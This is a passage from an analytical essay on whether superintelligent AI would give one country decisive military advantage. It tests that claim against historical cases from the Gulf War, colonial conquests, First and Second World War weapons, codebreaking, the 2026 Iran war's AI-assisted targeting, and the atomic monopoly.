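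The gap would vary by weapon because each requires a different mix of thinking and testing. With a two-year lead, a country might be 18 years ahead in jamming software, where *a* could plausibly reach 10, but only four years ahead in missiles, where *a* might be 3. The software lead could still decide a battle if better jamming made the enemy's missiles miss.

### Tasks with clear answers

The doubling that METR found at Anthropic applies to well-defined tasks, and Lorica cautions that it may not carry over to more complicated work. AI can try thousands of versions of a computer program and keep the best because each version either passes its tests or fails them. A computer can't confirm as conclusively that a missile will hit a maneuvering ship in bad weather, and someone in a weapons program must also decide which of a thousand test results shows that the design is wrong. METR's figure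 is therefore better evidence about jamming software than about missiles.

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI had made gains in biology, physics and mathematics similar to its gains in coding. Better mathematics could directly improve radar processing, guidance and codes. But better AI speeds up a physical science only as far as laboratories can keep up. Amodei expects AI to propose new drugs so much faster that, without reform, they would overload the system for testing and approving them. A weapons laboratory would have the same problem if AI produced more designs than it could flight-test. A superintelligence might choose much better designs, but a person or a robot would still have to test them.

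## Do one-sided wars show that a technological lead decides?

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence that AI would decide a war if it put one country's weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of everyone else's. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico, and the colonial wars of the 1890s are similar. The side with better weapons won most of these wars, but the losers usually had other problems too, such as badly trained soldiers, hostile neighbors or smallpox.

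### The Gulf War in figures

Situational Awareness puts coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner adds that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery.

Aschenbrenner's figure for coalition losses is about right. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 dead among 795,000 troops, and Aschenbrenner's higher number probably includes accidents. His figure for Iraqi tanks is plausible too. By Biddle's account, the air campaign destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the theater and left some 2,000, so about 1,850 were lost before the ground war began. The American corps that did the heaviest fighting then destroyed up to 1,350 more.

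The number of Iraqi dead is much less certain. Mueller (1995) thinks in *The Perfect Enemy* that it was probably no more than a few thousand. Shortly after the war, the Pentagon's intelligence agency had guessed 100,000, with a possible error of 50% or more. But American troops buried only 577 Iraqis, and of the 37,000 prisoners in American custody at the end of the war, only 800 needed medical attention. Since the wounded usually outnumber the dead by about three to one, tens of thousands of deaths should have left far more injured men. Many Iraqis survived the bombing by sleeping well away from their tanks, as American leaflets advised.

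Mueller also found that Iraq's army ranked sixth at best. An Air Force study estimated that no more than 336,000 Iraqi troops were in the theater when the war started, less than half the coalition's peak strength. If fewer Iraqis died, the victory was just as complete, but it is weaker evidence about technology. Mueller thinks low Iraqi morale and inept leadership did far more to decide the war than precise American weapons did.

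### Biddle's explanation

Biddle, a defense analyst, agrees that Iraqi failings mattered but denies that the Iraqis simply refused to fight. He estimates that the crews of at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, which is more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. In his view, the coalition's losses were so low because advanced weapons are far more devastating against troops who make mistakes than against troops who don't.

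His main example is the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry troop with nine M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. The troop destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles, and their fire destroyed one Bradley.

The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop shells, and on a flat desert they showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force. Many crews apparently took the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters, away from their tanks.

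Better tanks alone do not explain the result. US Marines fought in 1960s tanks that lacked thermal sights for spotting warm objects through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In US Army exercises in the Mojave Desert, skilled American troops playing the enemy with simulated Soviet-designed T-72 tanks nearly always beat units with the newest M1s.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a minute-by-minute computer simulation of the battle, which let them change one thing and run it again.

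| American side | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
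| Technology as in 1991, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Almost 50 vehicles made up more than 70% of the American force. Thermal sights work through a sandstorm but not through earth, so properly dug-in Iraqi tanks stayed hidden until the Americans were close enough for both sides to shoot.

Part of this supports Aschenbrenner. Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, and the better the attacker's technology was, the fewer mistakes the Iraqis could get away with. Few armies are free of mistakes. The standard was also very high, because the simulation gave the Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the two mistakes, as Biddle explained in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The row with neither mistake describes excellent soldiers, which Iraq did not have, in inferior tanks.

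Daryl Press, one of Biddle's critics, argued that either better weapons or better troops would have been enough. He pointed to the Burqan oil field, where Marines without the latest tanks beat back an Iraqi attack, and to Wadi Al Batin, where he thought the M1's armor made it nearly invulnerable even at close range. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan had the easier job of defending. He calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi Al Batin scored no more than 11 hits at point-blank range, yet knocked out four M1s. Other critics gave more credit to air power or to the coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were.

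Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the coalition won so easily, while Biddle asked why its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 Six-Day War. The coalition would probably have beaten even a competent Iraqi army, because it had far more troops and controlled the air. But a decisive advantage also requires acceptable losses, and keeping losses acceptable depended heavily on Iraqi mistakes.

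AGI complicates Biddle's argument because it might supply the skill as well as the weapons. It could plan the advance, direct the artillery and notice when a unit had fallen behind. But AI could also help the defender. A rival a year or two behind could probably use its own AI to avoid the Iraqis' elementary errors, such as failing to dig in their tanks and ignoring a silent outpost. The Gulf War is therefore a better guide to what the United States might do to a country with little AI than to a war with China. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly expects AGI to bring smaller gains against an advanced military than against an unprepared one, because breaking through dispersed, well-hidden defenders would still mean heavy losses.

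Armies have sometimes won quickly through good planning, without better weapons. Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940, although many French tanks had thicker armor and larger guns than German tanks. Weisiger observes that the German plan was a tremendous risk. If French and British generals had recognized it sooner, they could have surrounded the German army. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but the side using it could still lose.

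### Colonial conquest

The colonial wars come closest to Aschenbrenner's picture of a modern army fighting horses and bayonets. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener faced some 50,000 soldiers of the Khalifa, the country's ruler. Kitchener's artillery, machine guns and rifles killed around 10,000 of the Khalifa's soldiers, while fewer than 50 of his own men died. The Khalifa's state collapsed, and Sudan remained under British control until 1956.

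Technology mattered enormously here, but the Khalifa made it more effective by sending his men across open ground in daylight. Fifteen years earlier, the same movement had wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks. Hicks also had modern rifles, field guns and machine guns, but his men were exhausted and short of water by the time the Sudanese surrounded them. Kitchener avoided these problems by building a railway across the desert and bringing gunboats up the Nile.

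On 1 March 1896, at Adwa in Ethiopia, perhaps 100,000 soldiers under Emperor Menelik II routed an Italian-led force of about 17,000 and killed some 6,000 of its men. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October. The battle doesn't clearly show that an army with much better weapons can lose, because Menelik had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians, which left Italy with only a small lead. The Italian brigades also lost touch with one another on a night march with bad maps.

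Menelik had closed the gap without inventing or making the weapons, which is encouraging for any state that falls behind in AI. But his success depended on foreigners willing to sell, and it did not last. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and took the Ethiopian capital in seven months.

The conquest of Mexico gives even less support to the idea that weapons alone decide wars. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. Cortés took the city in August 1521 with no better weapons, but by then smallpox had killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of local allies, many of them Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to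 fight the Aztecs. Spanish technology helped, since Cortés built 13 small warships to control the lake around the city, but it would not have been enough without the allies, who fed his army and did most of the fighting.

A superintelligence might deliberately create the kinds of advantages that Cortés gained partly by luck. It could look for allies among a rival's neighbors, and Aschenbrenner expects it to invent new biological weapons. But many of the Spaniards were immune to smallpox because they had survived it as children, and that advantage would be hard to repeat.

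### Winning battles and losing wars

The United States lost about 58,000 people in Vietnam, while North Vietnam and its allies in the South lost perhaps a million. The Americans had helicopters, jet bombers and, by 1972, laser-guided bombs. North Vietnam still took Saigon in 1975, two years after American troops left. In Afghanistan, US-led forces and their Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months in 2001. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, when the American lead in technology was, if anything, larger. Even after the Gulf War freed Kuwait, Saddam Hussein remained in power, and American troops invaded Iraq 12 years later to remove him.

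The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan were fought over who would govern those countries. A state that only wanted to stop a rival's AI program could avoid that kind of fight. The war on Iran is a closer test, because the United States and Israel have relied mainly on bombing and a naval blockade instead of occupation. It is also the first large war in which the stronger side used modern AI throughout its targeting.

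### Maven and the war on Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combined data from sources such as drones, satellites and intercepted signals, and recommended targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped with the reasoning, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AI also helped protect American aircrews by cutting the time intelligence took to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

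On the first day, an American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182, as KEYT, a California television station, reported. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard site, and the targeting data apparently dated from before the school opened. CNN's sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to check the old data because they wanted to move quickly, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting software.

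How far AI was to blame is still unclear, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) calculates that at the opening weeks' average of about 500 targets a day, each would get less than three minutes of consideration. Old data could have caused the same disaster without AI, but at this pace people had little time to catch the mistake.

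American accounts of the result differ sharply. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said those forces met their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, looked instead at what the damage had accomplished and found in June that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals.

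The two governments signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but by 23 November talks had stalled and they were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Khamenei's son now leads Iran, which claims control of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route, and keeps attacking ships there. Iran claimed in early December that tankers were still hitting mines despite American protection, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

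The war is weak evidence about superintelligence, and nobody knows how much worse the United States would have done without Maven, since it was far stronger than Iran anyway. But the war shows where faster targeting stopped helping. O'Connor recounts that by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and Iran had not given in. Finding another thousand targets a day would have done little to change that. AI that could find every mine and hidden missile launcher around the strait might have changed it, because it would have taken away Iran's best means of holding out.

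## Have single weapons decided wars?

A single new weapon has rarely, if ever, decided a war between great powers. Japan was already close to defeat when the United States dropped the atomic bomb, the example people usually cite. Poison gas, tanks, dreadnought battleships, the German V-2 rocket and submarines all raised hopes of victory or lasting superiority. None achieved either alone, although submarines came close. These cases are a better test of whether one weapon can decide a war than the Gulf War or the colonial wars, because the countries that introduced the weapons faced opponents with modern industry and science.

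### Poison gas at Ypres, 1915

By early 1915 the armies in France and Belgium had dug trenches that neither side could break through. According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, armies expected poison gas to break the enemy's defenses and make the war mobile again. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, expected less and mainly wanted to hide the transfer of troops to the Eastern Front, so he had no large reserve ready to exploit a breakthrough.

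On 22 April, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders along a 6-kilometer front and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine toward the defenders. Many of the defenders panicked, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns, but they did not take Ypres. Two days later, Canadian troops with improvised masks lost only a little ground to another gas attack.

Cotton masks were reaching British soldiers by 3 May, and in June the army issued 2.5 million chemically treated flannel hoods. On 25 September it released its own chlorine at Loos. The wind was so weak that the gas lingered around the British trenches, where it caused more than 2,600 casualties, seven of them fatal.

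Germany regained the lead in July 1917 with mustard gas, which burned any skin a mask left bare. Britain suffered more than 14,000 casualties from it in three weeks and had no mustard gas shells until September 1918. Germany was still defeated, despite its 14-month lead over Britain in the war's most effective gas. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016), an encyclopedia article, estimates that gas killed or injured 496,000 people in the French, German, British and American armies. Most recovered. British medical stations admitted almost 161,000 gas casualties after mustard gas appeared, and 1,859 died. Gas remained useful for exhausting enemy gunners, who had to work in masks for hours, and by the end of the war about half of Germany's shells contained it. Russia suffered badly for longer, because its factories were slow to produce good masks and it took over a year to retaliate.

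### Tanks at Cambrai, 1917

British engineers developed the tank to cross barbed wire and trenches under machine-gun fire. Britain sent 49 to France and first used them at the Somme on 15 September 1916, where only 31 crossed the German lines, according to 1914-1918-online's *Tanks and Tank Warfare* (2016). Germany then had 14 months to study tanks before the first massed tank attack.

The British had 476 tanks for the attack at Cambrai, in northern France. The Australian War Memorial's *Battle of Cambrai* recounts that tank enthusiasts had proposed a large raid to prove what the machines could do, but the plan grew into a full offensive with eight divisions and more than 1,000 guns. On 20 November 1917 the offensive opened a gap almost 10 kilometers wide and 6 deep in the German line, and church bells rang in Britain. But by the end of that day 179 tanks were out of action, about 65 of them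 knocked out by German fire and the rest broken down or stuck. The British had too few reserves to exploit the gap. Germany counterattacked with 20 divisions on 30 November, and a week later it had won back about as much ground as it had lost. There were some 45,000 British and 50,000 German casualties in the battle.

Artillery, as well as tanks, contributed to the first day's success. British gunners had learned to aim from maps and calculations, without the practice shots that usually warned the enemy of an attack.

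Germany never caught up in tanks. It built only 20 of its own model, the A7V, while the Allies built more than 6,000 tanks. The Allies had the kind of lasting lead that advocates expect from AI, but their tanks wore out too quickly for them to make full use of it. The British sent 414 tanks into battle at Amiens on 8 August 1918, and four days later they had six that could still fight. The British army also had few agreed methods for using tanks together with infantry and artillery.

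### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

Britain designed HMS Dreadnought to outfight any other battleship afloat. It entered service in December 1906 and could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while other battleships could fire four. It was also faster, at 21 knots. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including about 50 modern ones of Britain's own, according to History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War*.

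Germany commissioned its first ship comparable to HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1909. 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) reports that by 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Britain stayed ahead because it kept outbuilding Germany. That fleet mattered a great deal in the war because it protected the blockade that cut off German imports. *Dreadnought* itself sank only one enemy vessel, a submarine that it rammed, and was in dock during the one great fleet battle, at Jutland on 31 May 1916.

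Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed HMS *Dreadnought* through, did not believe battleships had much of a future. Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* cites a 1904 letter in which Fisher predicted that submarines would soon drive every fleet out of the English Channel and the Mediterranean. He wanted fast, lightly armored battlecruisers to protect trade around the world. The navy built them but attached them to the main battle fleet. Ross's *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (2010) blames this misuse on the navy's unwillingness to change its strategy. Three battlecruisers blew up at Jutland, killing more than 3,300 men, though careless handling of ammunition was probably also to blame.

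### The V-2, 1944–45

The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. According to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, Hitler said in July 1943 that the V-2 could decide the war. German crews fired about 3,000 of the missiles from 8 September 1944 to March 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) reports that crews could aim the V-2 only at a large urban area, and that it cost at least ten times as much as the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb. Each V-2 carried about a ton of explosive, so the whole campaign delivered at most 3,000 tons in more than six months. British bombers dropped over 4,800 tons on Dortmund on 12 March 1945 alone. Some 1,600 missiles failed to close Antwerp, the Allies' main supply port. The article also reports that more than twice as many prisoners died building the V-2 and its factory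 as Allied civilians and soldiers died in the attacks.

The Allies had diverted guns and fighters to defend against the V-1. They had no way to stop a V-2 in flight, so they did not have to do the same against it, which reduced the advantage Germany gained from having a missile that could not be intercepted.

### Submarines in both world wars

In December 1916 the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain, which imported most of its food, to make peace within five months. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning on 1 February 1917, and in April the Allies and neutral countries lost more than 850,000 tons. But the campaign helped bring the United States into the war. In May the British began grouping merchant ships into convoys with armed escorts, which required no new technology. A submarine that might once have met 30 ships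 one after another now had to find a single group and face its escorts. By November, monthly losses had fallen to about a third of the April figure.

Germany tried again in the Second World War with about 1,150 submarines, which sank some 14 million tons of merchant shipping. They sank more than 700,000 tons in November 1942, their best month. But in May 1943 Germany lost 41 submarines, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. The Allies had combined long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers, better radar, radio direction finders and decoded German messages, and American shipyards were building merchant ships faster than Germany could sink them. Germany responded with the Type XXI, a submarine that could travel fast underwater. German shipyards completed 118, but only two set out on combat patrols before the surrender.

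American submarines did far better against Japan. With less than 2% of the US Navy's personnel, they sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost, and by 1945 Japan was importing almost no oil. Japan was slow to form convoys, could not replace its lost ships and sent its ships' routes in codes the Americans could read. Among the five weapons, American submarines are the best evidence that one kind of weapon can cripple a great power. But aircraft and mines sank most of the other ships Japan lost, and Japan fought on for months after its economy had begun to collapse.

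### Why the weapons disappointed

| Weapon | First use | Time until an effective counter | Time until the main enemy had a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | 11 days (cotton masks) | 5 months |
| Tank | September 1916 | None needed (existing field guns) | 18 months, in tiny numbers |
| HMS Dreadnought | December 1906 | None needed (existing mines and torpedoes) | Just under 3 years |
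| V-2 | September 1944 | None before the war ended | None before the war ended |
| German submarines, First World War | Unrestricted from February 1917 | 3 months (convoys) | Britain already had submarines |
| German submarines, Second World War | September 1939 | 3 years and 8 months | Britain already had submarines |

The counters were often simple. A cotton pad or a change in sailing schedules could at least partly undo years of German work. The V-2 failed without any counter because it could not hit anything whose loss would have stopped the Allied armies, and the Type XXI submarine arrived too late to matter.

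Commanders also had to decide when to use a new weapon. If they used it early, in small numbers and without a plan to follow it up, they lost the advantage of surprise, as Germany did with chlorine and Britain did with the tank. But by the time they had enough, the war might be over or the enemy might have built its own. Germany timed its use of mustard gas well, waiting until it had a vast stock and then firing more than a million shells in ten days, but it lacked the other resources it needed to win.

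Five famous disappointments cannot show how often new weapons fail. Prussia's needle gun, a rifle that soldiers could reload lying down, helped defeat Austria in seven weeks in 1866. At Königgrätz, the main battle, Austria and its Saxon ally lost about 44,000 men, many of them captured, while Prussia lost about 9,000. The war ended before Austria could rearm. But four years later France had a rifle with about twice the needle gun's range and still lost to Prussia and its German allies, because they had better artillery and organization.

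### Radar and codebreaking

Radar arguably decided the Battle of Britain in 1940. Without it, British fighters would have had to patrol constantly or take off too late to intercept German bombers. Germany also had good radar, but Britain had connected its stations to ground observers, telephone lines and control rooms that directed fighters by radio. Radar was much less useful without such a system. On 7 December 1941, an American radar station in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, but the officer who took the call told the operators not to worry about it.

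Codebreaking may have had an even greater effect. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Britain's codebreaking center at Bletchley Park and later became an official historian of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet would attack, but American dive bombers still had to find the Japanese carriers, and they sank four. British codebreakers lost access to messages to and from German submarines in the Atlantic for about ten months in 1942, when Germany added a fourth rotor to its cipher machine.

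Allied codebreaking in the Second World War is a closer parallel to AI than gas or tanks are. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) classes AGI as an information technology, which has military effect only when someone integrates it with hardware or infrastructure. Codebreaking was similar, since it was useless without ships and aircraft to act on the messages. But it worked for years because German leaders never accepted that the Allies were reading their codes. AI might give a country a similar advantage if its rival did not notice and so could not design a counter.

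### Technologies with many uses

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than specific weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that stayed accurate on long voyages and so let navigators work out their longitude. Inventors developed it for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The telegraph let governments direct distant forces almost in real time. Steamships, together with quinine against malaria, extended the reach of European armies.

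Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the gas attack at Ypres, had found a way before the war to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which Carl Bosch turned into an industrial process. The process let Germany keep making explosives after the British blockade cut off its supply of saltpeter from Chile, and it probably did more for the German war effort than Haber's gas did.

A country with strong industry may not need to be the first to invent a weapon. Ross recounts that the Royal Navy deliberately favored conservative designs in the late nineteenth century because British shipyards could copy a rival's improvement and build it in numbers faster than the rival could. In the Second World War, Germany had jet fighters that could outrun any Allied fighter in large-scale service, but it built only about 1,400 of them. The United States built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944 alone.

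This view of history is not clearly evidence against the advocates, since AI is also a general-purpose technology. If it multiplied factory output as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, the leading country would have industrial strength as well as new weapons. But most of the historical examples took decades to have their effect, and whether AI would be faster is disputed. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the major debates about AI's future are best understood as disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technologies themselves. Someone who compares AI to the steam engine will expect slower change than someone who compares it to the needle gun, even if they agree on what current AI can do.

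### Could a source of many weapons do better?

Advocates can reply that this history doesn't apply to superintelligence, because it would be a source of weapons rather than a single weapon. In Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the possible "superweapons" include some that nobody has imagined yet. Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, navies could have technology not otherwise expected for generations, while submarines designed for today's sensors were still entering service. The same might happen in stealth, codebreaking and batteries.

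Having many weapons helps against countermeasures. Suppose a superintelligence designs ten unrelated weapons, each with a 20% chance of being decisive. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. But if all ten need the same factories, and the factories have a 30% chance of producing enough in time, the chance falls to about 27%. More designs could not raise it above 30%.

Germany tried something like this at the end of the Second World War, when it sent the V-1, the V-2, a jet fighter and the Type XXI submarine into action within about a year. These weapons competed for the same materials and workers, and the jets were short of fuel and trained pilots. Germany's failure shows that several inventions can fail together for the same reasons. But it is weak evidence of what a strong country with superintelligence could do, because Germany was already losing and was nowhere near a century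 ahead in research.

A superintelligence should make fewer mistakes of judgment. It might have told Hitler that the V-2 was a waste of money, or told the British to save their tanks for a larger attack. Pruet and colleagues suggest that an AI that looked further ahead than its rival could set traps the rival could not avoid. It could also work out much of the doctrine for a new weapon in simulation before the weapon left the factory. But Weisiger warns that a military AGI might have blind spots, especially when first deployed, and that enemies would look for them. He also expects peer armies to destroy each other's best equipment so quickly that resupply would limit what AGI could do, much as breakdowns and losses limited the British tanks at Amiens.

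The advocates' reply is therefore strongest for software, which needs no new factories and can reach a whole army overnight. Missiles, submarines and drones still have to be built, however good their designs, so the reply is weaker for them, at least until robots can build them in large numbers.

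## How far does the comparison with the atomic bomb hold?

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually mean that one country will suddenly cross a threshold, hold a monopoly for a while and use it to build a world order. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI "resets the whole game board", like nuclear weapons "but potentially even more so". In the War on the Rocks commentary *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) observes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the bomb comparison has prevailed.

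People who want to restrain AI also use the comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that in 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the UN secretary-general proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But these warnings do little to support the claim that AGI would be militarily decisive. A technology could be as dangerous as the bomb without giving its first owner power over everyone else, and the bomb itself gave the United States less power than people often assume.

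### Hiroshima and Japan's surrender

An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on 9 August, hours before the second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender on 15 August. Because the bombings and the Soviet invasion came so close together, historians still disagree about which mattered most in Japan's decision to surrender.

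The historian Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, gives more weight to the Soviet attack than to the bombs in explaining Japan's surrender. According to a Japan Times (2005) review of his work, he holds that Japan would have fought on after the bombs if the Soviet Union had stayed out, and would have surrendered soon after the Soviet attack even without them. Japanese leaders had hoped that Moscow, then still neutral, would help them negotiate better terms, and their foreign minister was still pressing for an answer the day after Hiroshima. The invasion ended that hope, whereas the loss of a city was nothing new. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda notes that more than 300 American bombers had killed over 100,000 people in a single raid on Tokyo in March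 1945.

There is also evidence that the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. Hirohito's broadcast to the nation mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union, though his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union and left out the bomb. Hasegawa himself told Stars and Stripes that the bombs' impact can't be discounted.

Even if the bomb was the main reason for the surrender, Japan was already close to defeat and had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. Hiroshima is therefore stronger evidence that a breakthrough can finish off a losing enemy than that it can defeat an intact rival. The bomb also made the Soviet Union, America's main rival, move faster. After Hiroshima, Stalin brought the invasion of Manchuria forward by two days, and within two weeks he had turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash program.

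### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had very few of them: two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of them was ready to drop. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and in 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry it. According to a book extract published by CrimeReads, Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, pointed out that the government also had no official policy on when to use the bombs or against what kinds of target.

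In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated what would happen if the air force dropped 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They thought the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or do much to stop Soviet troops advancing into Western Europe.

The political gains were small as well. On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman announced that the United States and Britain would keep the secret of the bomb until they found a way to control it, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control, backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry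 atomic bombs, and flew food and coal into West Berlin to get around the blockade. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes or invading Western Europe, but nobody can be sure he would otherwise have tried.

The United States did build a new order among its allies in those years. It also produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods, paid for much of Western Europe's recovery and offered to defend the region. These would have been good reasons to join an American alliance even without the bomb.

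The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August, with a design based partly on stolen American plans.

An advocate could reply that the monopoly covered only the bomb's early years, and that AI would develop much faster. If American weapons research and production had run at ten times the normal speed from 1945, the country might have had its 1965 arsenal by 1947, with more than 31,000 warheads and missiles that could reach Moscow in half an hour. A monopoly on that arsenal would have been far more frightening than the one the United States actually had.

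### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Later history offers a test of this reply, because nuclear powers with large arsenals have often threatened countries that had none. For their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected 210 "compellent" threats, in which one state demands that another give something up or change what it is doing. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the threatening state used force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times. Their success rate was 20%, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Statistically, states did no better when they had nuclear weapons and their targets did not.

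Ten successes at a rate of 20% mean about 50 threats, so the gap between 20% and 32% could be due to chance. But if nuclear weapons made threats much more effective, the data would probably show it. A more serious problem is that the data leave out countries that gave in before anyone threatened them. Nuclear powers may also demand more. Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-15*, praise the book but differ considerably in their criticisms. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win.

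Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the failures partly by the nature of the weapon. A nuclear bomb is a poor tool for seizing disputed territory, and using one over a minor dispute would have such serious consequences for the attacker that the target may not believe the threat. AI superiority might not have this weakness, because a state could use it to black out one port or disable one warship, then escalate if the rival refused its demands. The disappointing record of nuclear threats is therefore good evidence that a monopoly on destructive power does not make rivals obey, but weaker evidence about a technology with many smaller uses.

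### Where AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Panda points out that no such figure exists for computing power, because the danger of an AI system also depends on its data, training methods and design. The finished system is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. A thief would still need chips to run the system. Advanced chips are physical and hard to make, so a country that controlled them would have something closer to a monopoly on uranium.

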